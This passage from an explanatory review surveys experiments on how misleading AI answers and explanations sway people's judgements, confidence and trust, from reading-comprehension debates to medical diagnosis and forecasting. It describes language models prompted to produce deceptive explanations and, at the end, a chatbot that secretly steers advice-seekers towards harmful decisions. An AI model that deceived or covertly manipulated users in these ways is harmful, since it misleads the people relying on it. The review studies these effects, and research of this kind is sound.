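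Judges leaned slightly towards the side that offered more material. For every ten extra words in an argument, the share of judges choosing its answer rose by about 1.2 points, relative to the share of people who chose that answer from the passage alone. Each extra snippet came with a rise of 4.2 points when judges also had arguments, and 2.8 points when they had only snippets. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so a preference for length would have helped the wrong side about as often as the right one. The researchers did not assign lengths at random, so the longer arguments may also have been better ones.

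### What the survey can say about self-doubt

The researchers then offered a paid survey about strategy to the 102 workers who had done at least ten questions in each condition, and 91 completed it. Of these, 51 said they had chosen to use the arguments. Another 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them midway because they found them too misleading. The researchers could not classify the remaining 19 as trusting or mistrustful.

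In discussing these answers, Parrish and colleagues suggest that misled workers might second-guess their intuitions and might "only rely on information that is grounded in the passage", meaning the snippets. The conjecture concerns both workers' self-doubt and their later behaviour.

The survey gives little support to the claim about self-doubt, because nobody asked the workers how much they trusted their own judgement. A worker who ignored the arguments may have doubted that she could tell the honest one from the misleading one. Or she may have thought she could find the right line faster by herself, which is closer to self-confidence, or wanted to answer more questions in an hour. The researchers would have counted her among the 21 in any case.

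The 21 also include people who never used the arguments, and so can hardly have been reacting to a bad experience of relying on them. Only the workers who changed tactics midway describe anything like an after-effect, and the paper does not give their number separately.

Even for those workers, the experiment has no suitable comparison group. Everyone who took the survey had been through all three conditions and so had read false arguments. To attribute a change to being misled, the researchers would have needed similar workers who answered the same questions with the same feedback but read only honest arguments.

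Some of the mistrust probably came from the set-up rather than from being fooled. Each question came with two arguments for competing answers, so workers could tell before reading them that at least one was likely to be misleading. When a commenter asked what the participants had been told about the quality of the arguments, Bowman replied that he assumed this was clear from the basic set-up. A person can sensibly distrust a source that argues for the wrong answer half the time without losing faith in their own judgement or in AI advice generally.

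The rotation between conditions would allow a better test than the survey. Some workers answered snippet-only questions before reading any arguments, and others answered them afterwards. If being misled damages people's judgement, the second group should have done worse on these questions, or perhaps taken longer. Parrish and colleagues do not report this comparison, but they released the judges' results along with the arguments, so somebody could make it if the files record the order in which people worked.

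The researchers do report that, among workers who answered at least 50 questions in a condition, accuracy rose by about four points between the first ten questions and the last ten, with a similar rise in all three conditions. When arguments were shown, accuracy should have risen more if the corrections had taught people to see through misleading ones, and risen less or fallen if the corrections had undermined people's judgement. Both could have happened and cancelled out, but a large effect in either direction seems unlikely. The researchers suggest that people may have been getting used to the format, or may have found a moderately effective strategy.

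Mistrust of the arguments did not predict accuracy in any condition. In the condition with arguments, workers who said they ignored them did about as well as those who said they read them, as one would expect if the arguments did not help on balance.

Workers who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who said they didn't. Falling back on the snippets, as in the second half of the conjecture, would therefore have been reasonable in this experiment, although people who read snippets may just be more careful. A writer could still have influenced judges who did this, because the number of snippets swayed judges even when there were no arguments.

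Parrish and colleagues regard general mistrust of the arguments as logical and perhaps desirable, but they call ignoring the arguments entirely "an unintended consequence of our design". This was a problem for the study, since an argument can't help a judge who doesn't read it. They also ask whether it is a mistake to give people misleading information from the outset. They answer that question-answering systems already mislead people, and that this may do more harm when nobody has warned them.

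### Counter-arguments and the option to abstain

The writers in the April experiment did not respond to each other. The writer who defended the banquet never had to account for the rest of Si's sentence, because nobody pointed it out. The group's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, October 2022), added rebuttals. People again wrote all the arguments and rebuttals.

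Each new writer read one of the existing arguments and wrote a counter-argument. A writer on the right side earned 20 cents for each judge who chose the right answer. A writer on the wrong side earned 75 cents if the judge chose the wrong answer or abstained, and so earned as much by leaving the judge unsure as by convincing her.

The question in the printed example is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its master, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The honest argument is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. In the counter-argument, the misleading side first calls this argument "deceptive" for hiding the masters' ill intent, then repeats that the masters are likely to be bounty hunters. General mistrust does little to help a judge here, because the misleading side is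 appealing to it.

The researchers rated a sample of the writing for quality from 1 to 10. Counter-arguments for right answers averaged 7.9 and those for wrong answers 7.1. The researchers also noticed two kinds of question. On questions of fact, the writer defending the wrong answer had to quote out of context or lie, and was at a strong disadvantage. On questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, the two sides were more evenly matched, and some answers were open to honest disagreement. The question about Si Pond's humbleness looks like one of these.

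The judges were also freelancers. The researchers hired 32 and kept the best 16 after a pilot. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgement instead of 90 seconds. They always saw the passage and snippets, and for some questions they also saw the arguments. They judged each question after the opening round and again after the counter-arguments. When they weren't shown arguments, they made the second judgement after seeing only the extra snippets from the counter-argument round. They answered on a slider with three degrees of confidence on each side and an option to abstain in the middle. After the second judgement they saw how much they had earned.

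At first the bonuses made it worthwhile to answer if a judge was at least 60 per cent sure. The judges were more confident than the researchers had expected. Several said in a survey that they avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive, or because they thought the task was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. The researchers then raised the threshold to 75 per cent and told the judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong. Under the original bonuses, a judge who was 65 per cent sure would earn about 19 cents on average by answering with moderate confidence, and 15 by abstaining. Under the new ones, she would earn at most 17 cents on average by answering, and 20 by abstaining.

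| What judges saw | Threshold for answering | Judgement | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 60% | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Snippets | 60% | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Snippets and arguments | 60% | First | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Snippets and arguments | 60% | Second | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Snippets | 75% | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| Snippets | 75% | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
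| Snippets and arguments | 75% | First | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |
| Snippets and arguments | 75% | Second | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Counter-arguments did little to improve judges' accuracy. At the lower threshold, they changed almost nothing. At the higher threshold, correct answers rose by about four points between the two judgements, but they also rose by more than three points for judges who saw only the extra snippets.

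At the lower threshold, judges who read arguments were wrong about three percentage points more often than judges who did not. On the questions they chose to answer, they were right 78 per cent of the time on the first judgement, compared with 81 per cent for judges who saw only snippets. At the higher threshold, both groups were right 82 per cent of the time. Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do more harm when little is at stake, and none when people have a good reason to hold back from answering.

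The results for confidence follow the same pattern. At the lower threshold, judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. At the higher threshold, they were slightly less often confident, whether right or wrong.

None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. With abstentions left out, the researchers found no reliable effect on accuracy from the arguments, the counter-arguments or the threshold. On the full confidence scale, only the change in threshold had a reliable effect (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01). The 12 in that result implies that the test used 13 judges, and an experiment that small can easily miss an effect of three points. The results are therefore weak evidence that the arguments did no harm, and the apparent harm at the lower threshold may be due to chance.

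Abstaining is the closest thing to a measure of self-trust in either experiment, because a judge who abstains doesn't trust herself to answer that question. But it also depends strongly on money and instructions. When the threshold was raised, the share of abstentions on the first judgement rose by 15 percentage points among judges who read only snippets and by 19 among those who read arguments. The judges also had more experience of being wrong by then, which may account for part of the rise. If being misled by arguments makes people doubt themselves, the rise should be larger among judges who read arguments. It was, by about four points, but the test on the full confidence scale found no significant interaction between the arguments and the threshold.

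## Experiments with wrong AI advice and its explanation

The New York University judges chose between arguments that people had written for opposing answers. In another group of experiments, mostly from human-computer interaction and medicine, a single AI system gives one answer and explains it. Several of these experiments also record people's answers before they see the AI's, so researchers can count how often people give up a right answer for a wrong one. The experiments are mainly about persuasion, so they can show how a misleading explanation affects people who don't yet know it is false.

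### What an explanation adds to a wrong answer

A wrong answer can persuade people even without an explanation, so measuring the explanation's effect requires a comparison with the same answer given alone. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, made this comparison with true and false news headlines. Their 589 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some participants saw only the label "true" or "false". Others also saw a reason, which GPT-3, an early large language model, generated by completing the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because". All participants received a mixture of right and wrong feedback.

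A wrong label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a misleading explanation increased the first effect by 0.32 points and the second by 0.72. The explanations had a clear effect, but roughly 70 per cent of the total came from the label. If people treat stories like headlines, most of the reader's shift towards the stowaway would have happened even if the system had named it without an explanation.

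Danry and colleagues also report that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this analysis, and the measure favours misleading explanations. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can go up by only one point if the AI agrees with her, but can go down by three if it doesn't. Wrong advice contradicts sensible people more often than right advice does, so it has more room to change their ratings, however well it is written.

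Participants noticed some bad arguments. The researchers had checked whether each reason, if true, would establish the answer. For false headlines, misleading explanations that failed this check left belief 0.35 points lower than those that passed, which is about as much as explanations had added. For true headlines there was no reliable difference, so people could give up a true belief even when the reason they were given didn't establish the answer. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that measures how well someone resists the first answer that comes to mind, were no harder to mislead.

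People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a misleading explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that such people may be overconfident. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so the explanation may also have made them feel that they knew the topic. If so, being misled would make people trust themselves more, as long as they didn't find out.

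Two trials with medical students had different results on whether correct explanations help. In a randomised trial with 111 novices, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), misleading explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over no explanation. Correct explanations did help in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student worked through 15 cases with five possible medicines. For every case, they divided 100 points among the medicines according to how likely each was to be right, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Only half of the students were given reasons with the advice.

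The AI was right in 73 per cent of cases. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, an average gain of 3.3 points across all cases. On these figures, explanations would lower overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than 44 per cent of the time. However, the harm occurs when the AI is wrong, which is when a human check is supposed to be useful.

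Khanna and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people treat a good explanation as a sign of a right answer. In their model, a student who sees an explanation *e* gives the advice extra weight:

$$\psi(e) = e^{\lambda q(e)}$$

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, *q* is the quality of the explanation, and λ is how strongly that quality sways the student. If λ is zero, the weight is 1 and the explanation makes no difference. Giving extra weight to good explanations makes sense if right answers tend to come with better ones. But Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model builds its explanation from the details of the case whether or not its answer is right, so wrong answers come with equally good explanations.

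The researchers used how far the students moved their points to infer how accurate they took the AI to be. With explanations, the students acted as if the AI were 88 per cent accurate when its advice was right and 79 per cent accurate when it was wrong. Both figures are above its true accuracy of 73 per cent. The gap between them means that the students could still tell good advice from bad to some extent, perhaps because they knew some medicine.

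Adding an explanation to wrong advice reduced students' accuracy more when the AI expressed uncertainty. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points among students who saw advice in the form "70 per cent B, 30 per cent A", compared with 3.1 points among those who saw a flat recommendation. Khanna and colleagues think that the stated odds left the students uncertain and that the explanation then seemed to settle the matter.

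### Growing surer of the wrong answer

People in these experiments generally became more confident in the wrong answer while they still believed it. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by how far students concentrated their points on one medicine, with 1 meaning complete certainty. When the AI was wrong, average certainty was 0.840 without an explanation and 0.886 with one.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a much larger rise. The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. These were about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

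| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and payment for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 44% | 3% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 27% | 9% | 16% |
| Confidence | 30% | 76% | not given |

The fall in accuracy is partly a result of the design, since anyone who follows advice that is nearly always wrong will nearly always be wrong too. The other two rows are more informative. Almost everyone stopped saying they didn't know, and Marcoccia and colleagues found the same effect whether people had asked for the AI's answer or saw it automatically. Some participants who would have been right on their own asked the AI and ended up wrong.

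Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones raised the share of "I don't know" answers by only five percentage points. In the New York University follow-up, judges abstained much more often after a change in their pay. The experiments differed in their tasks and payments, but also in what people knew about their advisers. The judges knew that somebody was arguing for a wrong answer, while a person asking an AI about a football film has little reason to expect a mistake.

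Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberation. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers controlled whether its answers were right. *The AI Mind Trick*, a newsletter article about the research, reports that accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell about 15 points below the baseline when it was wrong. People followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time, and using it made them more confident even when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave found that people who surrendered more tended to trust AI more, enjoy effortful thinking less and score lower on fluid intelligence.

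The 15-point fall in accuracy is a better guide to how much damage the wrong answers did than the 80 per cent figure, which doesn't show how many people the assistant talked out of a right answer. Puzzles of this kind have a tempting wrong answer, so some people would have been wrong without the assistant, and people who choose to consult one are probably unsure to begin with.

It is also reasonable to become more confident after taking advice. Someone who believes an assistant is right nine times in ten should be about 90 per cent sure of what it tells her, even when she has no opinion of her own. If she is wrong to be so sure, it is because she overestimates how reliable the assistant is on this kind of question.

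Confidence in an answer is a poor measure of self-trust. A film-goer who half remembers a red uniform but accepts the AI's answer of blue may be 76 per cent sure of blue because she thinks so little of her own memory. Her confidence in the answer has gone up even though she has given up her first judgement. To find out whether she trusts herself less, researchers would have to ask how much she trusts her memory as well as how sure she is of the colour.

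The rise in confidence matters because people tend to check what they are unsure of. Teng and colleagues found no evidence of calibration among students who saw misleading explanations, meaning that their confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Such a student would have missed many of her mistakes if she had looked up only the diagnoses she was least sure of.

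### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

Explanations would still be useful if people trusted the misleading ones less. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 adults 40 exam questions each, with an AI's answer and a short explanation for every question. The AI's answer was wrong on 30 of the 40. Participants rated how much they trusted each answer from 1 to 7, without first answering the question themselves, and indicated what they based the rating on.

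In about 65 per cent of cases, participants said they had relied on the explanation. Their average trust in those cases was 4.53 when the answer was wrong and 4.59 when it was right, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they had relied on their own knowledge, their average trust was 4.47 when the answer was wrong and 5.76 when it was right.

Fan and colleagues treat prior knowledge as a partial defence against misleading explanations. It widened the gap in trust between right and wrong answers, but mostly because people trusted the right answers more. Wrong answers got nearly the same average trust rating from people who used their knowledge (4.47) as from people who used the explanation (4.53). That average may combine ratings from people who knew the answer was wrong and people who made the same mistake as the AI. People also rated their trust in wrong answers about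 one point lower on easy questions than on hard ones.

Whereas Fan and colleagues asked for ratings, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had people decide whether to accept each of an AI's answers to problems chosen to be too hard for them to check. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems, four of which the AI had solved correctly. Participants gave their own answer first only if they said they knew it immediately. They earned 25 cents each time they judged the AI's answer correctly.

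There were five groups of 25 people. One saw the AI's answer alone. The others also saw one of the following: an argument for the answer; points both for and against it; the reasoning trace, which is the long text that some models generate before they answer; or a summary of that trace. For each group, the researchers calculated what they call false trust:

$$\text{False trust} = \frac{\text{answers accepted that were wrong}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

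The last column of the table adds d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, which follows from the two acceptance rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
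| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Points for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, but by their own formula, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Explanations led people to accept many more right answers, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of what they accepted. People accepted 58.0 per cent of wrong answers when they saw the argument in favour, compared with 54.2 per cent when they saw no explanation, while the trace did not change this rate.

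They also conclude that only the points for and against made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but measured by d′, the reasoning trace did at least as well. The explanations differed mainly in how readily people accepted the AI's answers, which the criterion measures. It was about −0.4 for both the trace and the one-sided argument, compared with about −0.2 for the answer alone, so people who saw either explanation were readier to accept any answer, right or wrong. With points for and against, the criterion stayed at about −0.2, and people were somewhat better at telling which answers to trust than those who saw the answer alone.

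The groups were small, and each made only about a hundred judgements of wrong answers, so the seven-point difference between seeing nothing and seeing both sides could easily be due to chance. It is still more encouraging than the New York University results, in which arguments for both answers gave no clear benefit. The New York University judges could consult the passage, so they may have had less to gain from arguments than people with no way to check an answer.

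Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. People accepted 87 per cent of the answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36 per cent when they found it unhelpful. Their verdicts were right more often when they found the trace unhelpful (67 per cent, against 56 per cent). Traces that people couldn't follow seem to have made them more wary, often rightly, because most of the answers that came with such traces were wrong.

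### Who gives up a right first judgement

When an AI contradicts someone who is right, whether they keep or change their answer shows fairly directly how they weigh their own judgement against the system's. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) recorded many such choices in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Their 283 participants looked at data about Portuguese university students, such as grades and unpaid tuition, and predicted who would drop out. In each of 15 rounds, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and made a final choice. Depending on the group, the suggestion came with no explanation, with the important data highlighted, with a bar chart of what had influenced the AI, or with the same information as text.

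People's first choices were right 65.5 per cent of the time and their final ones 72.3 per cent, so the AI helped overall. They switched 34 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted a right first choice, and 48 per cent of the time when it rightly contradicted a wrong one.

Text was the most persuasive format, especially for people who had no experience with AI. After reading a text explanation, these people gave up 73 per cent of their right first choices when the AI was wrong and 77 per cent of their wrong ones when it was right, so they followed the text almost regardless of whether it was correct. People with AI experience who saw the same texts gave up 37 per cent of their right choices and 51 per cent of their wrong ones. They were more sceptical of all advice and also somewhat better at telling good advice from bad. Bar charts were an exception, as experienced people who saw them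 gave up a right answer 59 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. The researchers present these breakdowns as description and did not test each one statistically, and some of the subgroups must have been small.

People may have read little of the text. In 45 per cent of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. To check whether people were reading, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87 per cent of those shown it did not follow it. This check may understate how much people read when the AI disagreed with them, because the instruction came with a suggestion that matched everyone's first choice, and people spent about twice as long when the AI disagreed. Still, people may have been persuaded partly by the presence of an explanation rather than by its content.

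An earlier experiment by the same group does not always fit the view that explanations increase reliance. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 people used the lyrics and a 20-second clip to guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI called ABBA-cadabra, which the researchers had rigged to be right half the time. Half of the participants also saw a bogus explanation with each prediction. To produce these explanations, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and asked ChatGPT to explain why it pointed to a winner or a loser. One explanation included praise for an Austrian singer's "emotive delivery", although the system was supposedly given only the artist, the country and the lyrics. None of the participants remarked on this kind of mistake.

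Seven of the 40 people given explanations switched to the AI's prediction at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who were not. A difference this small could easily be chance. The people given explanations had also, by luck, done better on their first guesses (70 per cent right against 63), so they had more reason to stick with them.

More strikingly, people in both groups followed the AI in only 8 per cent of disagreements, compared with 43 per cent in the drop-out study. They may have felt entitled to their own views on pop songs, and they had already committed themselves on all ten before seeing any predictions. Among the 31 who completed the trust questionnaire, however, those given explanations reported more trust in the AI, with a median score of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, against −0.55 for those without. Bogus explanations may therefore have made the system seem slightly more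 trustworthy without making people more likely to follow it, though 31 people are too few to be sure.

The two experiments also had opposite results on response time. People who took longer over their first choice were less likely to give it up in the drop-out study, but more likely to in the Eurovision study. People can take longer either because they are working out a firm view or because they don't have one.

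Expertise protects people from wrong AI advice better than familiarity with AI does. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, with an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Xu's biomedical informatics department at Columbia, reports that explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. If those are percentage points, lay people gain on average only when the AI is right more than about 62 per cent of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing rationale for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

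Xu's explanation is that experts can check the AI's reasons against what they already know, while less experienced people treat those reasons as part of the evidence. This fits the results of Fan and colleagues, whose participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones only when they had some relevant knowledge.

Knowledge may not protect people who lack confidence, though. Khanna and colleagues sorted their medical students by ability and by how sure they were. Explanations helped the overconfident novices most, by 9.9 points. They helped able students who were suitably unsure of themselves by 3.6 points, but harmed them by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. A student who has the right answer but is unsure of it is most at risk from a good argument against it. If being misled does make able people second-guess themselves, it could leave confident students vulnerable in the same way.

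Columbia DBMI reports that lay people and even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before making up their own minds. Showing explanations first made the physicians particularly deferential. People who see the AI's diagnosis first have no diagnosis of their own to compare it with, so they have to come up with an alternative after reading reasons to accept the AI's.

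To count how many people give up a right first judgement, an experimenter has to ask for that judgement before showing the advice, and asking seems to make people more resistant to the advice. Many people who use AI systems ask the AI first and think about the answer afterwards. The switching rates in the drop-out and Eurovision studies may therefore understate how often wrong advice replaces a judgement people would have reached on their own.

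### Effects on people who never find out

A misleading explanation can also do lasting damage when the advice is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, a study led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style. Some worked without AI, some received advice alone, and some received advice with a correct explanation. A fourth group received correct advice with a wrong explanation, so they might learn the right name for a style but a false way to recognise it.

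The researchers then took the AI away. People who had seen the wrong explanations did worse at classifying buildings by themselves, and their descriptions of how they did it showed flawed reasoning. They had also done worse while the AI was helping them.

These people still believed the false rules they had learned from the AI after its advice stopped, which is a different harm from the self-doubt that Parrish and colleagues had in mind. Because the AI's answers were correct, they had little reason to doubt either it or themselves, and they could well have felt more competent than before. If they later failed an exam on architecture, they might blame their memory rather than the AI.

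Trust in the adviser can likewise survive many errors. In the study by Fan and colleagues, three quarters of the AI's answers were wrong, yet participants' overall trust in AI was about the same at the end as at the start, although a minority's trust fell. How much people trusted one answer had little effect on how much they trusted the next. Trust gradually declined only when people repeatedly noticed something wrong.

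An experiment that conceals the right answers can't measure how people change once they learn they were fooled. Danry and colleagues told participants only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive. In the drop-out study, Spillner and colleagues did not reveal whether each choice had been correct, because they didn't want that knowledge to affect how much people trusted the AI.

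## Experiments in which people find out they were misled

Experimenters reveal the truth in several ways. Some show the right answer after every question. Others warn people partway through a conversation that the adviser is manipulating them, or tell them afterwards. In some research on false news, people learn only that some of what they read is likely to be false.

### Correct answers after every question

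In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) report five experiments on how people react to a forecaster's mistakes. They introduce the experiments with a comparison similar to the following. A driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and loses twenty minutes will probably shrug it off, but if her GPS had suggested the detour, she might stop using it. The algorithms in the experiments were simple statistical models that predate today's chatbots. The results are still useful because participants rated their confidence in themselves as well as in the machine, whereas the New York University researchers did not ask the 91 workers they surveyed for both ratings.

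In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done, using information such as test scores and work experience. One group began with 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third saw their own forecasts, the model's and the true results, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. A larger experiment, with 1,036 people, had the same design, but people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers.

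The table gives average confidence from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| | No practice | Saw own results | Saw the model's results | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: confidence in the model | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| Students: confidence in oneself | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| Airline passengers: confidence in the model | 3.75 | 3.61 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| Airline passengers: confidence in oneself | 2.92 | 2.78 | 2.83 | 2.90 |

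Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it by about half a point in the student task and a little less in the airline task. Their confidence in themselves hardly changed, and none of the differences in those two rows is statistically reliable. Yet people who saw both sets of forecasts had made larger errors than the model. Their forecasts missed the students' true ranking by 27 percentile points on average, compared with 23 for the model. In the airline task, they misplaced states by about eight places, compared with about four for the model.

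In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. In three of the four, this was also true among people who had seen the model beat the human forecaster. Avoiding the model lowered people's expected earnings. In the student task, they would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves.

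These results fit Lee and Moray's idea that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves, with only trust in the machine changing. Dietvorst and colleagues found that lower confidence in the model explained part of the move away from it, but they did not detect any part explained by confidence in the human forecaster. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human, so people would usually need to trust a machine more than themselves before choosing it.

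People may judge their own mistakes more gently than a stranger's, but the evidence is weak. In another of the experiments, 354 people were each paired with one of the original admissions officers, a stranger to them, and chose between that person's forecasts and the model's. Average confidence in the stranger was 3.11 among people who had seen no results and 2.79 among those who had seen the stranger's results. The officers' average confidence in themselves was 2.70 among those who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen their own. Only the drop in confidence in the stranger was statistically reliable, but the two drops, 0.32 and 0.23, are too similar to show that people judge themselves differently from strangers.

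Participants rated their confidence only after choosing whom to bet on, so some of them may have adjusted the ratings to justify the choice. A more serious limitation for the question of self-doubt is that the model persuaded nobody during the practice rounds, because people made their own forecast before they saw the model's, and the model gave no reasons. They therefore had no chance to find out that they were bad at judging advice. The experiments show that people readily blame a machine for its errors, but they do not test the harder question of whether people blame the machine or themselves for having believed it.

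People in the control groups were more confident in the model than in themselves, so "algorithm aversion" here doesn't mean a dislike that people bring with them. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, but they note exceptions. People relied more on friends than on recommender systems in matters of taste, such as books and jokes, and several studies found that people turned to human judgement after seeing an algorithm err. The aversion can also change. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts, even slightly.

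*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, by Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), comes closer to the experience of being misled, because participants had to decide whether to believe the AI before they learned the answer. Each person saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then saw whether they had won. The researchers based the questions on fictional premises so that nobody could know the answers or look them up, which left the AI's stated confidence as the main clue.

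For most of the session, the AI's stated confidence was a good clue to whether its answer was right. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time, with a stated confidence of 45 to 85 per cent when it was right and 20 to 55 per cent when it was wrong. But after ten questions, the AI gave one group five wrong answers in a row, with a stated confidence of 70 to 100 per cent. It then returned to its earlier pattern for the remaining 45 questions.

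Bets averaged about 5 cents in the group where the AI gave five confidently wrong answers, and 7 cents in the group that saw only normal questions. People reacted less strongly when the five answers were right but given with low confidence. On the questions that followed, people gained 4.0 cents per question if the AI had been confidently wrong and 4.2 if it had been right but hesitant, compared with 5.2 in the group that saw only normal questions.

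Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. The table shows how people were doing after the fortieth question, when at least 21 normal questions had followed the last of these errors.

| Confident errors seen | Average bet after question 40 | Right about the AI after question 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% |
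| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% |

A single error had no statistically reliable effect on bets. Five errors lowered them for the rest of the session, and more than five did not lower them further. The people who saw five had nearly caught up with the control group in judging when the AI was right (90 per cent, against 92), but they were still betting 1.5 cents less. Wins and losses were the same size, so anyone who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong could expect to gain most by betting the full 10 cents.

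Some caution was reasonable at first, because high stated confidence had suddenly stopped indicating whether an answer was right. By the end, there was much less reason for caution. A participant who tallied the answers given with 70 to 85 per cent confidence would, on average, have counted about 14 right and two or three wrong over the whole session.

People were betting on their own judgement of the AI's answers, although the researchers treat the size of the bet as a measure of trust in the AI. Someone who had decided the AI was hopeless could have called every answer wrong and bet 10 cents each time. Smaller bets suggest that people had become less sure whether to believe the AI, which is closer to self-doubt than the researchers' description implies.

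However, participants could have become less sure of their verdicts without doubting their own judgement. They had little to go on except the AI's stated confidence, so losing faith in it would be enough to make them less sure. To tell self-doubt from distrust of the AI, the researchers could have offered the same people bets on a task without any AI. People who doubted only the AI should bet as much on that task as the control group would.

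The doubt spread from one subject to another. In a further experiment, the AI answered both trivia and mathematics questions but was confidently wrong about only one subject. Bets fell by an estimated 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Sperber and colleagues' account of vigilance predicts this kind of spread, since people who form a general impression of a source will carry it across topics. The same AI answered all the questions, though, so the result doesn't show that people would trust other AI systems less.

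### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Unlike the statistical model and the simulated AI, the chatbot in a 2026 experiment by Smith, Eslami and colleagues, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried to argue people out of their beliefs. The researchers recruited 500 people in the United States who wanted to talk to an AI for advice, and analysed the results of 488 after excluding technical failures and similar cases. The chatbot secretly tried to steer all of them towards a harmful conclusion. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

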